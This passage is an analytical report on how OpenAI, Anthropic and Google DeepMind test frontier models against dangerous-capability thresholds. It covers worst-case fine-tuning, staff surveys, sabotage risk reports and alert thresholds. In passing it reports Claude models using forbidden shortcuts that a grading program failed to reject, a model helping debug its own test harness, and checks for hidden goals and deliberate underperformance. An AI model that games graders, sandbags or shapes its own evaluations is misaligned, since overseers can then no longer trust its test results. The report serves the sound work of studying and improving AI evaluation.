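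*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The OpenAI team trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in cybersecurity, where it trained on hacking exercises. The team then compared these versions with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High in both fields, and with models whose weights were already public.

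The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology compared with the open models, but that it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after robust fine-tuning with what OpenAI calls its "field-leading training stack". These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

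The method addresses the biggest weakness of an ordinary test. Unlike METR in 2024, OpenAI had the weights, along with large amounts of computing power and engineers who probably knew more about training such models than almost any attacker. It is hard to think of a better stand-in for attackers in the kind of human-bounding argument Clymer describes.

The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence. It places gpt-oss below High only if o3 really was below High, and o3's rating came from tests that OpenAI treats as lower bounds. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by July it could no longer rule out High in biology for ChatGPT agent, so o3 may have been quite close to the High threshold. If o3's scores were too low because its testers had missed something, the error would carry over to gpt-oss, unless the same omission had also lowered the scores of the fine-tuned versions.

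OpenAI also wanted to release the model it was testing. Its team had to decide when to stop fine-tuning the model to be dangerous, and a company hoping for a low score has less reason to keep trying new methods. That doesn't make the result wrong, but an outside team with the same resources would be a better check.

### When a stronger test can replace a higher rating

A stronger test can replace a precautionary rating if it removes the uncertainty that made the precaution necessary. For gpt-oss, the main uncertainty was how much fine-tuning could add to the model's capabilities, which OpenAI could largely resolve by fine-tuning it. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was mainly uncertain whether good written answers would help a novice in a laboratory. Fine-tuning would have raised the model's scores on the written questions without resolving that uncertainty.

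The same doubt applies to gpt-oss in biology, but in OpenAI's favour. If even the fine-tuned model does badly on written questions, it probably can't guide a novice through the practical work, whereas a model that does well on them may or may not be able to do so. Harder elicitation is therefore most useful for a model well below a threshold and least useful for one that already passes the tests.

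A model's worst-case score also has to be far enough below the threshold to allow for the tester's mistakes. Suppose a hypothetical model scores 30 per cent on a test with a threshold of 60, then 42 after the developer fine-tunes it for the worst case. The developer has measured 12 points of the possible improvement, but it still needs to argue that attackers won't find another 18. If the fine-tuned model had scored 57, the developer would have learned that it should not rely on the lower rating.

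A developer can use both methods on a hosted model. It can apply the stronger safeguards at launch, run the slow tests afterwards, and lower the rating if they go well. OpenAI left this option open for Astra in biology. A mistake in either direction then does relatively little harm, because the developer can change the safeguards at any time.

### Weights that cannot be recalled

A test of downloadable weights has to remain valid for as long as people can use the model. Suppose that outsiders find ways to add 3 points to the invented model's fine-tuned score of 42 every six months. A developer that hosts the model and retests it twice a year needs to allow for only about 3 points of growth at a time, and can add safeguards when the score nears the threshold of 60. If the weights are public, the model reaches the threshold after three years and the developer can do nothing about it. At 6 points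 every six months, that takes only eighteen months. The developer must therefore forecast years of progress in elicitation, which nobody can do reliably. Some later techniques would probably overlap with the fine-tuning the developer has already done, so the score would grow more slowly than an untouched model's.

Public weights also change which attackers the developer has to consider. The High threshold in biology concerns novices, who mostly can't fine-tune a large model, but one skilled person can do it and publish the result for any novice to download. The developer therefore has to compare its own testers with the most capable person who might share a fine-tuned version, which is a much higher standard than a typical attacker's skill.

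OpenAI's comparison with other open models is a partial answer. By the time outsiders have raised gpt-oss to a dangerous level, they will probably be able to download something stronger, so withholding gpt-oss would have protected people for only a short time. This is a good argument about the effect of one release, but it weakens when every developer uses it. If the best open model scores 40 and five companies in turn each release a model that scores 4 points higher than the one before, no company has raised the best score by much, but the fifth model reaches the threshold of 60.

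OpenAI avoided this problem by asking separately whether gpt-oss could reach High and whether it would advance the frontier. The framework's baseline for biology stays fixed at 2021, so the threshold for High doesn't rise as other companies release better models. The framework does let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must then say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. A downloadable model seems unlikely to meet the last condition if the competitor's model is also downloadable.

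A developer can reduce the forecasting problem by hosting a model for some months before publishing its weights. It would see what users get out of the model and could repeat the worst-case fine-tuning with newer methods while it could still cancel the release. This delays the release but gives outside testers a chance to beat the developer's score. It does not help with techniques invented after the weights are public.

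## Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could do a researcher's job. Its automated tests for that threshold had already reached their ceiling with Claude Opus 4.5. It also had no method comparable to OpenAI's for gpt-oss, which was to fine-tune the model and measure the result to estimate how dangerous it might become.

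### The threshold

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a capability threshold called AI R&D-4 for models that could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic feared that models able to do substantial AI research could speed up the field until Anthropic's methods of assessing risk no longer worked. A model working inside the company might also sabotage it. Either could happen without theft by attackers, so the relevant level of elicitation is what Anthropic itself can achieve with its best tools.

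A model above the threshold needed an affirmative case and the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic already applied to its Opus models. An affirmative case is a written argument that identifies the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. A higher threshold, AI R&D-5, covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and it called for security strong enough to stop theft by states.

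### Tests at their ceiling

Anthropic's tests for AI R&D-4 were mostly well-defined technical problems with expert-written solutions for comparison. They included speeding up a kernel (a small program that does the heavy arithmetic on an AI chip) and writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. A second suite contained scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers had worked on. The table combines the results Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

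| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, best run | 100× (on average) | 252× | 190×, or 427× with an experimental scaffold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× | 34× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, best run | 12 | 19.5 | 22.0 |
| Building a scaffold for a weaker model, best run | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.86 |
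| Writing a compiler, complex cases passed | 90% | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Hard software repairs, out of 45 | 22.5 | 21 | 21.2 |

The last row is for a lower checkpoint that covers ordinary software engineering, so it is odd that both models fell just short there while passing most of the harder research tests. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold on every task in its first research suite except forecasting, but by Anthropic's own figures the model also fell short on the compiler's complex cases.

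A low score on these tests would have been strong evidence that a model was below the threshold, because an entry-level researcher should be able to do most of the scaled-down projects. A high score showed only that the model could solve short, tidy problems. Anthropic estimated that the hardest tasks would take an expert about 40 hours, whereas a researcher has to choose and manage work over many weeks. Once most scores were above the cutoffs, Anthropic said that the automated tests were no longer useful for ruling out that a model had reached the threshold, and it planned to stop using the first suite.

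The kernel test also showed a large elicitation gap. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speedup with about 40. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6's best run was just short of the 8-hour mark and below the older model's best run. With the experimental scaffold, it easily passed the 40-hour mark. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools were limiting the model's performance. It did not report trying an experimental scaffold on the other tests, so outsiders don't know whether scores on the compiler or forecasting tests would have risen as much.

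Other errors inflated scores. Anthropic's scaffold repeatedly prompted the model to look for further improvements. On restricted versions of the kernel test, this often led Claude models to use forbidden shortcuts that the marking program failed to reject, and Anthropic stopped treating those scores as reliable. Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could have used this to influence its own results, but considered the risk small for Opus 4.6.

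Anthropic's automated tests for its next biological threshold were also saturating and could no longer rule out that a model had crossed it, but Anthropic could still run controlled trials. In one, experts using Opus 4.6 wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols contained 6.6 critical failures on average, far above the cutoff of 1.8 that Anthropic used to rule out the threshold. Anthropic had lowered this cutoff from 4.5 since earlier rounds, which makes a rule-out easier, but the result for Opus 4.6 would have been the same under the old cutoff. For AI research, Anthropic had no trial of this kind and asked its staff instead.

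### Asking the staff

Anthropic surveyed employees about both models, but changed the participants and the question between rounds.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | 16, including staff from general research and infrastructure |
| Question | Can it completely automate a junior researcher? | Is it more than 50% likely that, within three months, better scaffolds and tools could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? |
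| Line for a rule-out, set in advance | Under half say yes, and the median productivity boost is below 3× | None |
| First answers | No one said yes | 5 said yes, 11 said no |
| Answers after follow-up | No follow-up reported | No one said yes |
| Reported productivity gain | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152% |

The participants in the first survey spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work and kept notes. Two called Opus 4.5 a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. Under its criterion, Anthropic could still have ruled out that the model had crossed the threshold if eight of the 18 had said it fully automated the job, as long as the median productivity boost stayed low. Most participants said they would rather lose access to Opus 4.5 than to Claude Code, so Anthropic concluded that the scaffold contributed more to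 their productivity than the model did.

The second question was better in one respect, because it covered improvements over the next three months as well as the model's current performance. Anthropic also had a good reason to widen the sample, since heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, though people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. But because Anthropic changed both the question and the sample, the two results can't show whether opinion changed between the models.

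In the second survey, three people initially said replacement was likely with three months of improvements, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic considered several of these answers inconsistent with the same people's other responses. For instance, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Elsewhere in the same document, it says simply that none of the 16 people surveyed believed the model could be made into a replacement.

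Such misunderstandings are plausible, and a developer should correct them. But Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the 11 who said no, and checking only the yes answers can lower the count but not raise it. The five also knew their employer was asking about an answer that could affect a release. The final count would be more convincing if the company had asked everyone to explain their reasoning before it looked at the totals.

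The sample was also small. If the 16 participants had been a random sample, zero yes answers would be consistent with up to 21 per cent of all technical staff saying yes (exact 95 per cent interval). The original five yes answers would be consistent with 11 to 59 per cent. Anthropic chose the participants deliberately, so the real uncertainty is harder to calculate. Outsiders had some chance to check the survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's first Risk Report, lists the survey questions and details of the follow-up among the unpublished evidence that Anthropic shared.

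### Anthropic's case and its critics

Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. Its best evidence was probably a preliminary look at how its own staff used the model. Anthropic found many real research tasks that the model failed to complete but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The threshold requires full automation, so frequent failures of this kind are strong evidence that the model had not crossed it, unless better tools would remove them. Anthropic gave no figures for these failures. Survey participants also said that the model lacked taste, struggled to revise a plan after learning something new, and lost track of large codebases. Some still thought it had enough raw capability for the job, because with help it had sometimes finished a week's work in under a day.

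The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the release but not with the method. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), he accepts that the model was probably close to but below the threshold, partly because he still finds the test scores informative. He objects mainly to the 50 per cent cutoff in the survey question. An employee who saw a 10 per cent chance of replacement would answer no, but Mowshowitz thinks that chance should be enough to put the model above the threshold. If all 16 participants had put the chance at 40 per cent, they would all still have answered no. He also asks how many yes answers would have changed the decision, and whether the follow-up in effect reminded people how important it was to say no.

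Asking each participant for a probability would have met the first objection with almost no extra effort. In the earlier example with invented figures, a developer should raise a model's classification once the chance that it is above the threshold reaches about 5 per cent. A survey that records only whether people think the model is more likely than not to be above the threshold can't help with that decision.

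Other critics went further. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Barnett, co-author of *Declare and Justify*, who thought that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to stop development temporarily. That may be true of the spirit of those commitments, but under the version in force in February 2026, crossing the threshold required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case, and Anthropic could supply both. Chris Painter of METR said that as question-and-answer tests saturate, every developer must choose between quick surveys and slow, expensive trials. He asked whether society would wait to act until someone had proved the danger from start to finish.

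### Whether Anthropic made the showing

Anthropic had treated Claude Opus 4 as above a threshold because it could not show otherwise, and the same rule applied to Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz argues that a developer must rule out the higher level, not merely find it unlikely. This is stricter than version 2.2 of the policy, which asked Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. If "unlikely" means less than 50 per cent, the survey question matches the policy's standard fairly well.

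But the policy also expected Anthropic to make the case that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold, and Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" and that its distance from the threshold was unclear. Anthropic can hardly show that an unclear distance is large enough. The experimental scaffold makes this problem worse, because it more than doubled performance on one task without any surprising advance. Anthropic probably reached the right conclusion about the model, but its published evidence falls short of what its policy required.

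Treating the model as above the threshold would also have taken little extra work, because Anthropic was already providing the required security and had chosen to write the affirmative case. Anthropic would mainly have had to announce publicly that a model might be able to replace a researcher, and to show that the model was below AI R&D-5. Its tests for AI R&D-5 were still preliminary, and the security required at that level would have been much harder to provide.

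### The sabotage report

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report, meeting the standard for an affirmative case, for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. This would let it comply with the policy without deciding whether a borderline model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not write a full report for Opus 4.5 itself. It had published one for Opus 4, and said that a preliminary audit and newer safeguards would support at least as strong an argument for Opus 4.5.

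The report on Opus 4.6 appeared on 10 February, a few days after the model's release. In a note published the same day, Anthropic said that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The report concludes that the risk of the model taking actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". It does not cover deliberate misuse of the model.

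According to METR's (2026) review of the report, Anthropic claims that models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and that its tests, monitoring and outside testers found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. Anthropic also claims that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from this kind of assessment. This last claim rules out a dangerous capability, so the report still depends on a difficult judgement about the model's abilities, even though it avoids another. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not trust the result of one test of the model's skill at sabotage because it had too little confidence in its elicitation. Anthropic also checked for sandbagging, but that check had limits too.

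The report had most of the practical effect of a higher classification, since it supplied the one safeguard that AI R&D-4 would have added. It also removed a reason to want low scores, because Anthropic had to write it whatever the test results were. However, the report did not address the danger that automated research could advance faster than the company's ability to assess risk. The promise to write such reports also depended on the policy it was meant to satisfy, which Anthropic replaced two weeks later.

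### Version 3 of the policy

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI, it replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with one threshold for automated research, based on Anthropic's earlier definition of the higher level. The ability to replace an entry-level researcher no longer triggers any requirements on its own. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to produce an affirmative case at the research threshold, and now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety there. Another threshold covers models that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage in settings where people rely heavily on them. Anthropic promises to describe these models' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring in its Risk Reports.

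The new research threshold concerns the pace of progress. In version 3.0, a model reached it by being able to compress two years of AI progress, at the rate seen from 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the former. Anthropic revised the threshold again in July, in version 3.4. A crossing now requires Anthropic to determine that one of two conditions holds:

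- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

The normal rate in the second condition is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

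Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much training computation and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase in effective scale. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computation still grows only threefold, methods must become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement (3³) in one year. A survey in which staff say a model has doubled their productivity is therefore weak evidence about whether the company is near the new threshold.

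This definition describes what Anthropic fears most, AI speeding up its own development, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI tools, and a measured doubling may become clear only some time after it begins. Anthropic decided in July that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

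Version 3 also gives no detailed list of the tests that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic says it can't yet specify them in advance. Version 2.0 had already dropped tests chosen beforehand in 2024, but it required Anthropic to show that a model belonged in the lower classification. Under the new research threshold, Anthropic must instead determine that a model has crossed, so a model is now treated as below the threshold when there is doubt. The two revisions since February also show how easily a company can change a threshold while it is assessing models against it, even when the changes are reasonable.

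Anthropic promises Risk Reports every three to six months instead of fixed tests. The reports cover all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must explain how it weighed the evidence and whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. The information may be up to 30 days old when a report is published, so it could be about seven months old just before the next one. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research.

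GovAI values the added transparency but notes that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model above the research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review. According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. The new version weakens that incentive because crossing a threshold has fewer binding consequences.

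### Comparing new models with older ones

Later system cards have relied on comparisons between models. In May 2026, after tests that included automated AI research, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed the capabilities of the company's most capable model. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model. Anthropic had already judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and it saw no new worrying tendencies in Opus 5.

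These comparisons let Anthropic skip tests that no longer distinguish between models, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the comparison. The word "overall" also matters, because a model could match an older one on average and still be better at the work that research requires.

Such comparisons fit the old threshold better than the new one. AI R&D-4 described what a single model could do, while the second condition in version 3.4 depends on how quickly AI is improving. Anthropic could meet that condition without building a more capable model, by running many more copies of an existing model or giving it a much better scaffold.

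## Safety margins in Google DeepMind's framework and the EU Code of Practice

A model can become more capable between rounds of tests. Google DeepMind allows for this by setting an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability, so that it notices a model before the model reaches that level. Three of its Gemini models reached an alert threshold in 2025, but the company decided that none had reached the dangerous level. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls for developers to include a safety margin, which should cover poor elicitation among other things.

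### An alarm below the threshold

When Google DeepMind (2024) announced its Frontier Safety Framework, it promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical capability level, its term for a capability threshold. According to a critical blog post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, the first version called for a buffer of at least sixfold in effective compute, with tests after every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning.

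With those figures, a buffer of exactly six leaves no room for error. A model just under the alert threshold could reach the critical level by the next test, even if the testers had missed nothing. Anthropic used a buffer of the same size but tested after fourfold increases, which left a small margin.

In 2025 the company described the buffer by its purpose instead. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the alert thresholds were "significantly below" the critical levels, and if a model stayed under one, models were unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular round of testing. For this to hold, a developer has to set the alert threshold below the critical level by at least the growth it expects before the next round plus any elicitation gap that may remain. Suppose the critical level corresponds to 60 per cent on some test, models gain 6 points between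 rounds, and better elicitation would add 5. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 49 per cent.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and cyberattacks

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (*Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation of AI*, 2025). A week after the spokesperson first said this, Google had still not published a model card.

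The results Google eventually published are for later versions of the model. One table in *Gemini 2.5* covers versions up to 5 June, but the accompanying text covers versions up to 17 June, so readers can't be sure which version produced which score.

The alert concerned a critical level called Cyber Uplift Level 1, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut their cost at least tenfold. Google tested for this with 48 hacking challenges covering reconnaissance, making tools, using tools and staying hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 7 of the 8 easy challenges, 14 of the 28 medium ones and 6 of the 12 hard ones. Google set the hard challenges at the level of an experienced professional.

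That was enough to pass the alert threshold. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months, so it began testing hacking skills more often and sped up its work on safeguards. It still classified the current model as below the critical level because the model struggled with many of the hard challenges, which Google considered the most realistic.

The testers used a simple scaffold that let the model run commands and Python scripts, and they counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge, while the older models had 10 to 30. A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts has an 18 per cent chance of solving a challenge in 10 tries and a 64 per cent chance in 50. Some of the improvement over the older models may come from the extra attempts. That possibility does not weaken the alert, since an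 attacker can also try 50 times.

### Deep Think and the rewritten biology threshold

In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning at once, reached a second alert threshold, this one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach the critical level if it gave a poorly resourced attacker significant help that made them much more able to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to reach the alert threshold, and that the company needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level.

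Google released the model anyway, with safeguards it called precautionary. It used training and filters to stop dangerous answers, monitored use, closed abusive accounts and tested the safeguards against jailbreaks. It already had the level of security that its framework recommended for models at the critical level. The extra burden of caution was therefore fairly low, as it had been for Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.

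Google DeepMind published the final classification in November, in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company could not at first rule out that Deep Think was at the critical level, but later analysis "confirmed" that it was not. The report gives no details of that analysis.

By then Google had also rewritten the threshold. From September 2025, a model had to provide enough help in particular scenarios to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold under the new definition, although it did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology tests and showed no significant change on a virology test. Google kept the safeguards in place. Google DeepMind considers the new threshold better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, because a model can know a lot of biology and still add little to what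 an attacker could find online. But a newer model is now below an alert threshold that an older one had reached, and outsiders can't tell how much of the change is due to new evidence rather than the new definition.

Some of the evidence about Gemini 3 Pro was slightly stale. Google ran its full set of biology tests on an earlier version, and outside testers also used an earlier one. Google then compared its earlier version with the final one on general benchmarks, found no material change in capability, and ran a few more biology tests on the final version as a precaution. The Frontier Model Forum says such shortcuts are not yet reliable. The extra tests make Google's shortcut more convincing, though Google doesn't report what they were.

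### A harder test for Gemini 3 Pro

For cyberattacks, Google replaced a test that was about to become too easy for its models. The older challenges each covered one step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The new ones simulate whole attacks, in which the model must break in, map the network and break in again.

| Model | Older set, medium | Older set, hard | New set, whole attacks | Google's judgement |
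|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 | Not reported | Alert reached, critical level not |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 | Not reported | Same |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not the focus | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 | Same |

Deep Think solved two fewer hard challenges than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google had tested it because it seemed exceptionally different from the earlier models. The difference may be due to chance, or the scaffold may have suited Deep Think less well. Either way, a test with 12 hard challenges can't measure a model's capability precisely.

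Two of Gemini 3 Pro's 11 solutions used shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Google's specialists judged that the model could probably have solved those tasks properly and counted both, which was the cautious choice.

Google decided that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level largely because the model completed none of the 13 new challenges. The results were preliminary. If the 13 were a random sample of such attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a model that can complete up to 25 per cent of them (exact 95 per cent interval). Scoring only complete attacks also hides partial progress. A model that reliably gets through the first four of five stages scores zero, but it could save a human attacker a lot of work, and the critical level is about help to human attackers.

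In the same report, Google DeepMind says its judgements include a safety margin for the limits of its tests and of its understanding of the threats. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model as having reached that level and applies the corresponding safeguards. The margin covers error in the assessment and is separate from the alert buffer, which covers growth in capability between assessments. Google DeepMind doesn't give the size of the margin or the buffer.

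The cyberattack alert has now stayed in place through several models. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. The longer the alert continues without a model reaching the critical level, the less useful it is for judging how close a particular model is to that level.

### How a gap in testing delays detection

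Google's model could solve nearly all of one set of challenges and none of another. If the critical level is somewhere between the two sets, few tests can show when a model crosses it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a way to estimate how much such a gap in testing matters.

They place danger on a single scale, y. A model's true level is yₜ, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any of their tests detects. A function r(y) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. A test for something beyond the model's ability always fails, so the estimate is never too high. If the threshold is y\*, the chance that the tests show that the model has crossed it is

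1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to yₜ.

The integral adds up the sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. If there are no tests in that range, the integral is zero and so is the chance of detection, however far the model has gone past the threshold.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is at 60 and the sensitivity is 0.2 per point everywhere above it. The chance of detection reaches 50 per cent when the model is about 3.5 points past the threshold, since ln 2 / 0.2 ≈ 3.5. Now suppose evaluators have few tests between 60 and 70, so the sensitivity there is only 0.02. A model at 70 then has an 18 per cent chance of detection, compared with 86 per cent without the gap, and the chance reaches 50 per cent at about 72.5. If models improve by one point a month, the gap delays a 50 per cent chance of detection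 by nine months.

An alert threshold helps only if it falls where the tests are sensitive. In this example, an alert set at 55 gives five months' notice if the evaluators have good tests just above 55, but they still won't know when the model passes 60. A developer in that position has good reason to apply its safeguards at the alert rather than wait for proof, which is roughly what Google did.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests close to what the best AI models can do now and tests for more severe dangers. They acknowledge that r(y) is hard to estimate. Real dangers also don't fall on one scale, since an AI model may be good at finding software flaws and bad at staying hidden. Bova and colleagues' model is most useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget, and less so for predicting an actual delay.

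### The current framework and Gemini 4 Argon

The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, whereas in 2025 the company called them "significantly below". It still gives no number. The change may only be one of wording, but in the example with a critical level of 60 per cent, an alert at 57 would come too late. A model that scored 56 would not trigger the alert, even though the 5 points its testers missed would put it at 61.

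Google can also update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but it means that Google may respond to an alert by setting a higher threshold instead of strengthening safeguards. The framework does not require Google to publish its reasons.

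Google DeepMind says it seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" when testing for each threat. It concedes that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than it does in testing, and says its evaluations must therefore be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try significantly harder than Google.

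Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version that is materially more capable if the increase could undermine the case for its safety. It may also test more often if models are improving too fast for the safety buffer to be adequate. The main triggers depend on Google releasing something new, so a better scaffold that outsiders write for an existing model would not set them off. Google does also monitor how people use its released models.

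Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, distinguishes these from alert thresholds, which warn that a critical level may be near. A tracked level marks a smaller danger that needs its own safeguards. The commentary welcomes the change but objects that Google doesn't explain where "significant" ends and "severe" begins, or who can block a release.

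Google DeepMind published its latest assessment, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in October. It has a section on elicitation, separate assessments against the critical and tracked levels for weapons, and a section on whether the model underperformed on purpose in those tests. In his review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the report's length of 217 pages and notes that, according to its summary, Google can't rule out that Argon has reached various thresholds. He doesn't find the model alarming, but he complains that he often had "no way to tell" what a score meant and that Google sometimes switched between older models to get a comparison that favoured Argon.

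### What would change the company's mind

Zach Stein-Perlman had made a similar complaint in 2025, arguing that all the leading developers listed test results in their reports and then declared their models safe, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion or what results would have changed it. In biology, Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help an attacker past the main obstacles. It published scores only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers could not tell whether Google thought the model was worse than an expert or would be safe even if it were better. Stein-Perlman accepted that the hacking scores looked low enough, but Google had not published a cutoff for those either.

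Google's results on AI research tasks show why the cutoff matters. Stein-Perlman reports that the company first gave a model about 0.15 on RE-Bench, its only test in this area, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A score of 1 matches an expert's solution. In August 2025 Google DeepMind reported an average of 0.96 for Deep Think. In November it found that Gemini 3 Pro did better than the Gemini 2.5 models but was still "substantially below" the alert threshold. The threshold may well be above expert level, which would be reasonable for a test made of short, tidy tasks, but readers have to guess where it is.

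SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, found the same vagueness in the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. A developer that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards alone do not explain the low scores.

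Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. They also object to phrases such as "as appropriate", which leave outsiders unable to check whether a company kept its commitments. Google's later promise of "appropriate" scaffolding has this problem. To justify its elicitation, Google would have to say how much time, computation and fine-tuning it used, and why a capable attacker would not elicit much more from the model. OpenAI came closer to this when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for the worst case and described how.

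In the Deep Think model card, Google DeepMind wrote that it was withholding details of its threat models to prevent misuse. This is a fair reason not to describe which steps of a biological attack the model helps with, but a weaker reason not to publish the public test score that triggers an alert. Google explains more in later reports, including what the harder hacking challenges involve and what happens when the company can't rule out a critical level.

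Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may not match what a company does, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Google's testers may do more than the company promises in its framework.

### What the EU Code requires

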